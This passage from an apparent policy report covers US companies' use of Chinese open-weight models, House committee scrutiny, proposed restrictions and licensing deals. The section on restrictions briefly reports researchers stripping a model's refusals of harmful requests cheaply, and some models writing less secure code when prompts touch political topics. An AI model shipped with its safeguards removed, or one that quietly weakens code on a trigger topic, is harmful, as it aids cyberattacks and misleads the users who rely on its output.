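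Their examples are mostly companies without such contracts. Airbnb uses customized Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A support assistant wouldn't make Airbnb a Model as a Service business or a maker of AI work assistants. If Airbnb moved to Qwen3.8-Max, the US company that runs its models would be more likely than Airbnb to need the agreement.

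The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove. But DoorDash told the committees that, although replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, it could move most other uses almost immediately.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of what an AI product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). None of the recommendations that Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe would ban license agreements outright, but they would shrink the market for a host that sells to federal contractors and make it harder to sell a product without naming the Chinese model inside it.

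The chairmen also asked Trump to help American competitors by giving US open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and having agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

Congress can also pressure a company before any law passes. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that in April the committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere for their communications with Chinese model providers. A company that only downloaded weights may have no such communications, but a host with a revenue-sharing agreement would have drafts, emails and payment records.

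Trump administration officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Such a rule would leave agreements legal but might drive away some of a host's customers.

In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The announcement did not concern Alibaba or Moonshot.

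### Should the US restrict these models?

The best argument for restrictions is the risk of cyberattacks. The House report says that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits by itself. The model originally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but researchers lowered the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. The report also cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

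Opponents say a ban would hurt US companies more than Chinese ones. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that nearly 200 startups told the administration they rely on Chinese open-weight models because they can't afford the leading closed ones. Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

Large companies have also defended open models. In a July letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, Microsoft, Nvidia and others said such models strengthen competition. Just Security reports that Google and Amazon joined an appeal against restricting Chinese models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all in talks with Moonshot by late August, so they had a commercial interest in keeping Kimi K3 legal.

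Other critics think the government is targeting the wrong problem. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that officials' complaints were about fraudulent API accounts and smuggled chips, not open weights. Anthropic says it doesn't want a ban on open-weight models as a category. It wants the government to stop industrial-scale distillation, keep powerful chips from authoritarian states and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

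Banning only the agreements would do little to prevent cyberattacks, because the weights would still be public and attackers could use them without a contract. The ban would mainly cut the developer's income. That might justify it for someone who wants to slow Chinese developers, but testing the models or limiting where companies use them would be a better response to concerns about misuse.

### What could Beijing do?

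China could also disrupt an agreement. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can certainly stop companies from releasing weights but, as of August, had not considered the risk great enough to do so. A serious cyberattack that used a Chinese model could change that view. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, and the Jamestown Foundation sees signs that Beijing will regulate open-weight models in tiers.

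Lim and Wen (2026) write in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* that Beijing has political reasons to hold back, since it has pledged to provide AI as an "international public good".

China's existing export rules may matter sooner. Since 2020, China has restricted exports of some kinds of AI technology, and a company needs a government license to transfer them abroad, including through technical services. The Chinese government has let Alibaba and Moonshot publish their models' weights. It is less clear whether the rules would allow a developer to give a US cloud company private engineering help or the files of an unreleased model.

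A Chinese ban could not remove weights that a US host had already downloaded, but it could end technical help and access to later models. The host's agreement should therefore let it keep selling the current model if the developer can no longer provide that help or access. The host would need the same protection if the developer simply changed strategy, as Alibaba did when it decided to keep Qwen4-Max closed.
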